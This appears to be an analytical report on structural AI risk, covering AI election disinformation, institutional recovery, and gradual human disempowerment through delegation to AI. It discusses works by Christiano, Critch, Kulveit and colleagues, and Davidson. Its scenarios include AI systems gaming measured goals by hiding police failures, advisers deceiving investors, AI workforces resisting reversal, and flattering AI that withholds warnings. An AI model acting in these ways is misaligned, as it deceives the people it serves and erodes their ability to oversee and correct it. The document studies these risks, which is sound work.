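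Up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls that year in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results. The calls are evidence that voters were exposed to AI disinformation, but not that it eroded institutions.

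This evidence is also about AI in 2024, when it was much less capable and less widely used. In August 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that millions of people were using chatbots to find and create information about elections. Wider use gives AI more opportunity to inform or mislead voters, but does not show which it has done.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, measures trust more directly, through a field experiment at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. The experiment made some of the paper's readers more aware of how hard AI makes it to tell real content from fake. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1. If trust follows a bell curve, a fall of that size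 would move a reader from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 per cent immediately after the experiment. Five months later, the newspaper had kept 1.1 per cent more of them as subscribers, equivalent to a drop of about a third in the cancellation rate. Campante and colleagues suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes become more common, even if people trust it slightly less.

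The experiment found a small loss of trust, but the newspaper's ability to inform its readers did not fall and, if anything, grew. The result may not apply to people who do not already read a serious newspaper, since they could respond to the same warning by trusting nothing. The experiment also measured the effect of a warning about fakes, not of the fakes themselves. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of how to help people recognise false news, cites research showing that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, although many worry about it. Worry may therefore reduce trust even where AI has deceived few people.

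Hartzog and Silbey's claim about expertise predicts that officials, judges and teachers become worse at their work when they rely on AI, but none of these studies measures whether they do. Researchers could test this by comparing offices that adopt an AI system early with similar offices that adopt it later, and recording how well each copes when the system is unavailable. The evidence from news and elections shows wide exposure and a slight loss of trust, far from the breakdown that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe. It provides little basis for judging whether such a breakdown could develop over several decades.

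### Whether the loss would be permanent

Institutions have often recovered from severe erosion. West Germany built a democracy after other countries had defeated the Nazi regime in 1945. Spain held free elections in 1977, two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. In Romania, the army changed sides during the revolution of 1989 and the dictatorship fell.

Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might affect everyone, but not why people would be unable to rebuild. COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world, and most recovered. Her reply does identify one real obstacle to rebuilding, since a worldwide collapse would leave no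 unaffected region to help the others.

As long as the chance of recovery stays the same, even a low chance is enough in the long run. Suppose people who have lost self-government have a 10 per cent chance of regaining it in each decade. The chance that they are still without it is 35 per cent after a century (0.9¹⁰), but only about 0.003 per cent after a thousand years (0.9¹⁰⁰). Now suppose that their chance halves every decade, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The chance that they never regain self-government is

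0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

A loss is therefore permanent only if recovery is impossible from the start or keeps getting more difficult.

Recovery is a much weaker objection to the claim that erosion is a risk factor, because a shock can hit while institutions are still weak. In the earlier calculation, the chance of collapse over a century was 9.5 per cent with eroded institutions and 1 per cent with healthy ones. If institutions recovered after fifty years, the chance over the century would still be about 5.4 per cent.

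AI could make recovery harder by removing the conditions that helped in the past. Autonomous weapons might not change sides as Romanian soldiers did. An AI administration could continue a dictator's policies after his death, and surveillance could expose his opponents before they organised. If the regime were worldwide, no outside country could defeat it. Twentieth-century recoveries are weak evidence about such a world because every regime then needed human soldiers and officials.

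Most of these obstacles involve deliberate repression, though, which is misuse. For structure to be the source of catastrophe, recovery has to become harder even without a tyrant. Bales suggests several ways this could happen. People could lose the skills they would need to take decision-making back from AI, and AI systems could act too quickly for anyone to trace a problem to its cause. Any group that stopped using AI might lose out to groups that continued, and the people who benefited from the arrangement would have little reason to change it.

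One contributor to *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk*, an online discussion about slowly losing control to AI, is fairly confident that the public would recognise the mistake and ban the dangerous uses in time. The contributor finds hope in talks between the United States and China about keeping AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons. But a ban requires institutions that can detect the danger, agree on a rule and enforce it. Existing institutions may be able to do this now, while governments still depend on citizens for work and taxes. If AI reduced that dependence, citizens would have less power to insist on a ban, even if they understood why they needed one.

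## Gradual disempowerment through widespread delegation to AI

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. In gradual disempowerment, AI would end this dependence, and each step could be a sensible decision to hand work to a system that does it well. This makes gradual disempowerment the strongest candidate for a catastrophe caused by structural conditions alone.

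Delegating work does not by itself disempower anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. For example, a family that hires a builder can dismiss him halfway through the job. According to the paper, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They might still keep their formal authority. For instance, a parliament could keep approving the budget every year although none of its members understood the AI systems that wrote it.

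### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early account of such a process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between what people want and what they can easily measure. A city wants less crime, for example, but it can only count reported crimes. He argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for those that score well on what is measured.

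Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce complaints about the police. The system may first recommend better training. Later, the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to hide police failures or frighten people out of complaining. Officials can change the measure when they notice, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, officials will need AI to make the fixes, and that AI will also need a measurable goal. He thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they will be getting richer and the change will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He expects countries that slow their use of AI to fall behind economically and militarily.

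Christiano presents this as one of the main dangers "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. In one of his examples, advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is having an effect. If those advisers are AI systems that nobody told to deceive anyone, they are misaligned. His account is therefore not a clear case of structure as a source of catastrophe, although competition keeps countries from abandoning the systems.

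In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano explained why mass delegation would be hard to reverse. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way of getting it done. The AI workforce is also powerful enough to stop them, and most of the world's actors, counting the AI systems, would not want a reversal. Dependence could trap people even if every system obeyed its instructions, whereas resistance by the AI systems would involve misalignment unless somebody had told them to resist.

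### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more weight on competition between companies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario he calls the production web. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers discover that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that rely on it heavily can negotiate faster, so the rest have to copy them or lose business. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing then start trading with one another, until together they can operate without outside input.

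For years this seems to benefit people. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and competition law offers no remedy because its test is whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving human interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

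Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict regulations either loosen them or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it returns to its course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and anyone can walk in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, writes as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms.

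Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already observed that changing one actor may not change a structural risk much. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which removes slow producers, whoever they are, and so corrects any departure from the trend.

But Critch's story has the same weakness as Christiano's. The companies' real objectives come from training and are opaque, and Critch himself describes them as misaligned with humanity's long-term survival. A reductionist could say that a better management assistant would have prevented the disaster. Critch thinks the two explanations are compatible, like those of chemistry and biology, and that people should probably work on both the goals of AI systems and the competition between their owners.

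Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use the production web to illustrate harm from "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable for the technology. They divide the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads at a time when it helps its users.
2. Institutions hand over control to AI so that they can work faster and trade with partners that are equally fast.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
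4. Automated companies come to supply and buy from one another, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

Rapid automation becomes a threat when companies can trade in a closed loop that doesn't need people. As long as companies sell mainly to people, they lose money if their customers become poor or die. Critch and Russell compare a self-sufficient AI industry to colonies that began by depending on a home country and later revolted. People could also come to depend on the production web, much as some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. Even a successful shutdown could then bring decades of hardship and possibly famine, so people who understood the danger would still have a strong reason to put off acting.

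### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case that such a process could end in catastrophe. A leading machine-learning conference published a version of it later that year as *Position*. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
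2. They do so because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If they came to depend less on people, people would be less able to steer them, and the results could drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can make things worse in the rest.
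6. If several systems drift away together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system "aligned" when it satisfies human wants. This section uses "responsive" instead, to avoid confusion with the alignment of an AI system's goals. Unlike the earlier stories, their argument is that societal systems could become unresponsive even while each AI system follows its instructions. If they are right, the pathway could involve no misuse, misalignment or accident, and structure would pass the test for a direct effect.

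The argument relies mainly on institutions' dependence on people. People notice elections and boycotts, but they rarely notice this dependence, because nobody has lived in a society without it.

### A cup of coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee to explain why the economy usually produces what people want. Anyone in a rich country who wants a coffee can usually buy one. Farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all help to provide it, mostly for their own benefit. They serve the customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because she does work that somebody will pay for. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do much of the economy's work and, through their spending, decide most of what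 it produces.

The two percentages overlap, because people spend much of what they earn. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might earn 60 and households spend 70. If we ignore taxes and saving, households must already receive at least 10 from sources such as dividends and benefits. If AI then did most of the work and wages fell to 5, households could still spend 70 if they received 65 from other sources, and the coffee shop might sell as much as before. But its customers would no longer have anything to offer in return for most of their income. They would keep that income only as long as the law protected their property or the government chose to support them.

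People would also lose their leverage as workers. A general strike today could stop far more than 60 per cent of production, since most machines need someone to run them, but it would stop almost none in a fully automated economy.

Companies would have other reasons to automate besides the need to decide as fast as their competitors. They can copy an AI system in minutes, while training a human expert takes years, and employing people means complying with minimum wages and safety rules and paying payroll taxes. The expectation of automation could also speed it up. If students avoid radiology because they expect AI to take it over, hospitals will run short of radiologists and automate sooner.

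Earlier machines replaced workers, but most people found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may do the new jobs as well. People still had to decide what to calculate after calculators took over arithmetic, but AI can increasingly do both. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last of them. If the model is right, wages could rise for a decade and still collapse later.

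### Culture and the state

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with the community. This limited how harmful a culture could become. The limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of the world's text.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality and called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human interest.

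Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income, depend less on taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens. Profits from AI could have the same effect as oil revenue. The effect is not automatic, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

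Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated security forces to free governments from dependence on soldiers and police, but using AI to crush opposition is misuse rather than a structural risk. The argument about taxes better supports a direct effect of structure. A finance ministry that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may listen to those companies first, even if nobody plans to silence voters.

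The law could become harder to influence in a similar way. If AI systems draft and interpret most legislation, the law may become too complex for citizens, or even politicians, to understand without asking another AI system. Elected politicians would then decide less and less, even though elections continued.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as before or richer, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet basic needs.

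Their cultural example of relative disempowerment is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise produce more songs and films than ever but have little effect on how society develops.

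Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through higher prices. Suppose people's incomes double over twenty years, but AI companies need so much land and energy that the cost of food and housing quadruples. People could then afford only half as much food and housing, despite living in a booming economy with cheap entertainment.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bales, which distinguishes three things AI systems could do to people. They could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Neither kind of disempowerment requires AI systems that set out to dominate anyone. The paper also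 argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, so giving up control over the systems need not be a catastrophe in itself.

Permanent absolute disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe on almost any definition. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose. But 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that some versions could look like a utopia where benevolent AI systems manage a society of flourishing people.

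### Why one system may not repair another

If AI made the economy less responsive to people, they could still turn to the government, and if the government stopped listening, they could organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these remedies might fail.

Companies lobby the governments that regulate them, and their influence can do harm as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes. As AI companies grew richer, they would have more money to resist rules that protected human jobs.

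A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose citizens pay 80 units in tax and receive 30 in benefits. AI then takes most of their jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies, so citizens pay only 10 and receive 70. They may be better off, but they have lost a bargaining tool, because refusing to pay tax would no longer ruin the government. The government could also now ruin them by stopping their benefits. Similarly, a government that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they read.

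The temptation to delegate to AI exists throughout society. Companies want lower costs, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and lonely people may want an endlessly patient AI companion. A legislature that tries to keep people in charge of the economy is also under pressure to automate its own work.

This part of the argument shows that repairs have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks would usually outweigh the benefits. A basic income might reduce taxpayers' influence and still leave voters with enough power to defend it, especially if they introduced it early.

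### How fast the balance could shift

An invented example gives a sense of the timescale. Suppose automated firms produce 1 per cent of the world's output and grow by 30 per cent a year, while human-run firms produce the rest and grow by 3 per cent. Every AI system does what its owner wants, and nobody intends any harm. After *t* years, the ratio of automated to human-run output is

(1 / 99) × (1.30 / 1.03)ᵗ

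The table shows automated firms' share of output, along with a slower case in which these firms grow by 10 per cent a year.

| Years | Automated share at 30% growth | Automated share at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
| 20 | 52% | 4% |
| 30 | 92% | 7% |
| 40 | 99% | 12% |
| 140 | more than 99.9% | 99% |

Human-run firms never shrink in this example. After forty years they produce more than three times as much as at the start, but their share has fallen below 1 per cent. Anyone who looked only at their sales would see steady growth. The timing could also mislead people, because little seems to happen in the first ten years and most of the shift takes place in the next twenty.

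The result depends heavily on growth rates that nobody knows. Societies would have only a few election cycles to change their laws if growth were 30 per cent, but more than a century if it were 10 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent is also extreme. It would make the whole economy about 29 times its original size after thirty years, and shortages of energy, land or materials might stop it long before then.

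Some people expect an even faster change. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated in 2024 a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of this probability falling between 2030 and 2040. To go from 1 to 99 per cent of output within ten years, the automated firms in the example would have to grow by about 158 per cent a year. This indicates how abrupt the change would be, but it does not refute his estimate, because people could lose control before the share reached 99 per cent.

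### From output to control

The arithmetic leaves out the most disputed step, from production to control. Automated firms would not control 99 per cent of output merely by producing it. Shareholders already own factories they have never visited, and governments tax companies whose products ministers could not make themselves. If people kept owning and regulating the automated firms, they could become extremely rich and still decide how to use the wealth. For the example to end in disempowerment, owners, voters and governments would all have to lose control.

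Owners might lose control because using their authority became too expensive. 80,000 Hours describes a board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plunge because the systems had a far better strategy. The directors keep their legal powers but learn not to use them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check what it was doing.

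They also cite Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that passive owners can fall behind. It is weaker evidence that the owners of machines could lose power to the machines, because the aristocrats lost power to other people.

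Voters might keep all their legal rights but have less influence over what government does. 80,000 Hours notes that officials may not understand the AI systems behind public services well enough to change them. A newly elected government could therefore have a clear mandate but no safe way to carry it out. It would also have less reason to try if it depended on AI companies for most of its revenue.

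Governments might hesitate to limit delegation to AI for fear of falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

These reasons are predictions about how people and institutions would behave. They do not follow from the growth rates, and an account that omits them is incomplete. Chin, for instance, models gradual loss of control as a sequence in which general-purpose AI displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy, and classifies the sequence as unintentional. In Chin's account, people lose their autonomy because without jobs they could not afford what they need to survive. This would happen only if owners did not share the wealth and voters could not make the government redistribute it.

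### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

Direct evidence about delegation is still limited. The most detailed comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

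An AI model first discarded conversations in which none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For delegated action, a severe rating meant the user was handing over many decisions in different areas of life. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95 per cent were within one level.

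Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of borrowed moral judgements and of delegated action were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

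Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In some conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent the chatbot's answer almost word for word and came back for the next message.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm in 0.018 per cent of conversations, in which users had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some immediately regretted sending a message and felt that it did not sound like them. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

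In over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although it stayed below 10 per cent. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. New models may have contributed, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people will hand over influence because they like what they get in return. It also suggests that companies could encourage unhealthy reliance just by giving customers what they prefer. But ratings were well below average when users had already acted against their values, so some people object once they see the consequences.

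The study covers one company's product, and most of its evidence comes from single conversations, so the researchers could not follow a user over months. Anthropic employs some of them, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. These connections could bias the findings in opposite directions, since a company may want its product to look safe and researchers may want to find support for their own theory.

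A larger problem is that the study measures something different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person sees the world accurately and acts on her own values, and they acknowledge that gradual disempowerment would be more permanent, structural and pervasive. Gradual disempowerment could occur even if the study found no risk in any conversation. For example, software development accounted for about 40 per cent of the conversations and showed very little risk, but if AI replaced every programmer, the profession would lose its economic leverage whether or not any user regretted a conversation.

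Labour's share of income bears more directly on the argument, because it measures how much of the economy's income people receive for their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that the share has stayed around 60 per cent over the long run, which gives no sign that machines have made workers dispensable. But this is weak evidence about the future, because the share could stay stable for years before falling. In the growth example, automated firms still produced only 9 per cent of output after a decade.

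Kulveit and colleagues suggest several other measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would measure influence better than the number of people who use a chatbot. A company may use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for thousands of jobs a day while its managers can still stop any of them, so a better test would be to record how often managers overrule the agents and what they lose when they do.

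### What is observed, inferred and conjectured

The six claims differ greatly in how well evidence supports them.

| Claim | Status | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Societal systems broadly serve people | Observed | People have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived, despite wars and pollution |
| 2. Voting and dependence keep them responsive | Voting observed, dependence mostly inferred | The history of taxation, schooling and armies |
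| 3. Less dependence would make them less responsive | Inferred | Rentier states |
| 4. AI may pursue harmful rewards more effectively | Partly observed, then inferred | Recommendation algorithms that make content more addictive |
| 5. Losses spread between systems | Observed in some cases, but conjecture that repairs would fail | Corporate lobbying, such as that of the tobacco industry |
| 6. People would permanently lose their influence | Conjecture | No precedent |

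The argument also depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to improve steadily, though not suddenly, until few important jobs are left for people. If progress stopped earlier, the remaining jobs could give people a lot of leverage. For example, a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a country's planes, however much of the rest of the airline industry is automated.

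The third claim has the best historical support of the claims about the future, but rentier states are evidence for only part of it. They show what can happen when a government needs less of its citizens' money. No government has yet stopped needing its citizens' labour, loyalty and obedience at the same time. That might be much worse than no longer needing each one separately, or people might respond to such an obvious danger sooner than to a slow decline in tax revenue.

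The sixth claim is the most speculative because it requires the loss of influence to be both large and permanent. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, and Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. For structure to be a source of catastrophe in the way they describe, well-aligned AI, human ownership and public resistance would all have to fail to stop the process while people still had enough influence to reverse it.

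## Whether aligned AI or public resistance would prevent gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of society even if every AI system worked as intended. If so, structural causes alone can lead to an existential catastrophe. Some critics think aligned AI would protect people from this, and others expect the public to fight back long before people lost control completely.

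### Three senses of "aligned"

If a town's only water company put an AI system in charge of prices, whether the system was aligned would depend on whom it was supposed to serve.

An AI system may count as aligned if it does what its operator wants. This is close to the "intent alignment" that Christiano described in his AXRP interview. If a company wants higher profits, a system that lawfully raises the price of water to increase them is aligned in this sense.

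An AI could instead be aligned with a person it represents. A customer might have her own AI agent that checks her bills, writes complaints and tells her the truth even when it is unwelcome. Although the agent would serve her faithfully, it could not find her another water company.

AI could also be aligned with humanity as a whole. Such a system would consider whether the town was becoming dependent on a company that nobody could control, and would not help cause that dependence even if the company told it to.

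| What AI systems do | Could people still lose control? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every system does what its operator wants | Yes | Operators include companies and governments, whose aims can conflict with people's interests |
| Everyone also has an AI that serves them personally | Disputed | People would have good advice but might be unable to act together |
| Every system serves humanity as a whole | Almost certainly not | The systems would refuse to contribute to the loss |

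Jan Kulveit drew a similar distinction in an online reply to a critic. He thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment holds if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that the argument fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection.

Structure stops counting as a source of catastrophe if people define misalignment broadly enough, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. They might count AI as aligned only if it serves all of humanity, or they might call institutions "misaligned" too. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that the misalignment of our civilisation may be a second alignment problem. Under that definition, if a government neglects its citizens because it no longer needs their taxes, the neglect counts as misalignment,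 even though it results entirely from the government's incentives.

People who regard structure as a source of catastrophe could also define alignment in a way that favors their view, by counting literal obedience as alignment. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep users on its website, and the system does so by making them miserable, which the company never wanted. Under that definition the system is aligned, so they would blame structure for harm caused by the system's bad design.

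To test fairly whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment, we have to assume that every AI system does what its developers and users intend, since this report defines misalignment as failing to do that. The questions are then whether people could still lose control, and whether faithful personal AI advisers would prevent it.

### Christiano and Critch

Christiano and Critch disagree partly about the same question. Critch's story of the production web describes automated companies that stop needing people. By Christiano's definition, the AI systems in this story are misaligned if they are not trying to do what anyone wants. Critch puts more weight on the competition between the companies.

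One participant in their debate guessed that Christiano and Critch really disagree about how much effort it will take to check that AI systems are still doing what people want. On this reading, Christiano expects the checks to become much harder as AI becomes more capable. Critch expects them to stay fairly easy, needing few people and little time, but thinks even that would eventually cost a company too much.

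How much human checks slow a company's growth matters a great deal. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one drops all human checks and grows by 30 per cent a year. If checks slow the other company's growth to 29 per cent, it will still have 46 per cent of their combined output after twenty years. If they slow it to 20 per cent, it will have only 17 per cent. If checks instead delay the company by one month at the start and it then grows as fast as its rival, it will have more than 49 per cent.

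Keeping humans in control is therefore a severe competitive disadvantage only if it remains expensive year after year. That could happen even if AI systems are aligned, for instance if customers would not wait an hour for a manager to approve what a system could do in a second. But if managers could set the goals, let the system work and review the results later, the cost might be close to that in the 29 per cent case.

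### Owners and taxpayers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) makes the most detailed case that aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, wrote the post as rough notes after spending a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He thinks the most convincing versions of their argument either rely on misalignment or leave some people in power.

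Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages. But some would still own companies, land and shares, and they could let AI invest their money without supervising it. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to people. If the systems did earn wages, competition might leave them nothing to save by pushing those wages down to the cost of their computing power, because companies can quickly build more of it.

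If AI systems earn more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. If AI systems earned 40 out of a total income of 100, a 50 per cent tax on their share would leave people with 80. Davidson also suggests that governments could give every citizen money to invest and let them spend only the interest. This income would not depend on a new decision to support them each year.

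Kulveit replied that all of this relies more heavily on the state. Property rights last only as long as governments enforce them, though people in Britain and the United States think of them as very stable. Davidson asked why this reliance would matter more than it does now. One answer in the discussion was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

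Another reply pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest at the time in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with excellent advice. Such obstacles are more a reason to expect inequality between people than a loss of human control, because AI systems would be at least as restricted.

Kulveit's stronger point is that nominal ownership may not bring control. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back to the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The present king has almost no such power. Human shareholders could similarly receive income in name but have little influence over its use.

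Another reader objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. On this account, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrenders elsewhere, than a gradual loss of power that nobody resists. In that history, one group of people also took power from another, so it is weak evidence that people as a whole could lose power.

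### Who shapes what people want

Davidson expects wealthy humans to keep control of culture as well. AI may produce most films, books and arguments, but people would still choose what to buy. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people whose lives were going well.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing American debate on Twitter. He believes these people affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. But ownership may not help if each media company must make whatever attracts the most attention or lose its audience.

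A reader of the exchange gave a better reason for optimism. The French court read Voltaire despite his hostility to its privileges because few writers were as witty. AI could make witty writing plentiful, so people could choose the writing whose message they preferred. Even if groups that wanted people to stay in charge paid for only 1 per cent of all content, that might be enough to compete for an audience's limited time. This assumes that people could find it, which would depend on the companies that recommend content.

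### Warnings from AI

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the top AI companies would lose their influence, even if most people lost theirs. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could ask truthful, superhuman AI advisers where their decisions were leading. He thinks there may be only a few dozen of them, few enough to negotiate. He suggests that in the worst case they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take control of the resources.

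Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies in this way. He thinks the person at the top is often more the organisation's servant than its master. A chief executive who stopped pursuing growth, for example, might soon be replaced. He therefore expects institutions to have AI that serves the institution's interests, even when these conflict with the interests of the people nominally in charge.

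Duvenaud describes how this might happen in a government that uses an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want the AI's written principles to put world peace first, while others want them to favour the country's own interests. They settle on a muddled mixture, and rival factions keep trying to edit it. The system ends up helping one power structure grow, and most people permanently lose their influence.

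Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal duties, such as protecting its people. The answer may be that no official could change the goals alone. But one faction seems to win in Duvenaud's example, so the example would be better evidence for concentrated power than for everyone's disempowerment.

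A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave another reason why leaders might ignore good advice. A leader could accept an arrangement that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left his AI unconstrained. If enough leaders did this, others might have to follow to keep up. Davidson thought this scenario involved misalignment, since a leader could instead hand over control to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author insisted that it did not, because people facing a hard choice sometimes prefer a short-term gain.

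Davidson's most interesting attempt to answer his own objections to the scenario involves AI that flatters people. Suppose companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer systems that praise them and their political side. Truthful systems also make the companies look bad by criticising their products. The companies stop selling truthful systems and persuade themselves that the flattering ones are honest. Governments do the same because they want AI that justifies their policies, and nobody gets a clear warning that people are losing control.

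These systems do what their makers intend and give users what they ask for, so they are aligned with their operators. But they do not serve the people they advise, who would be better off knowing the truth. The example shows especially clearly that whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means.

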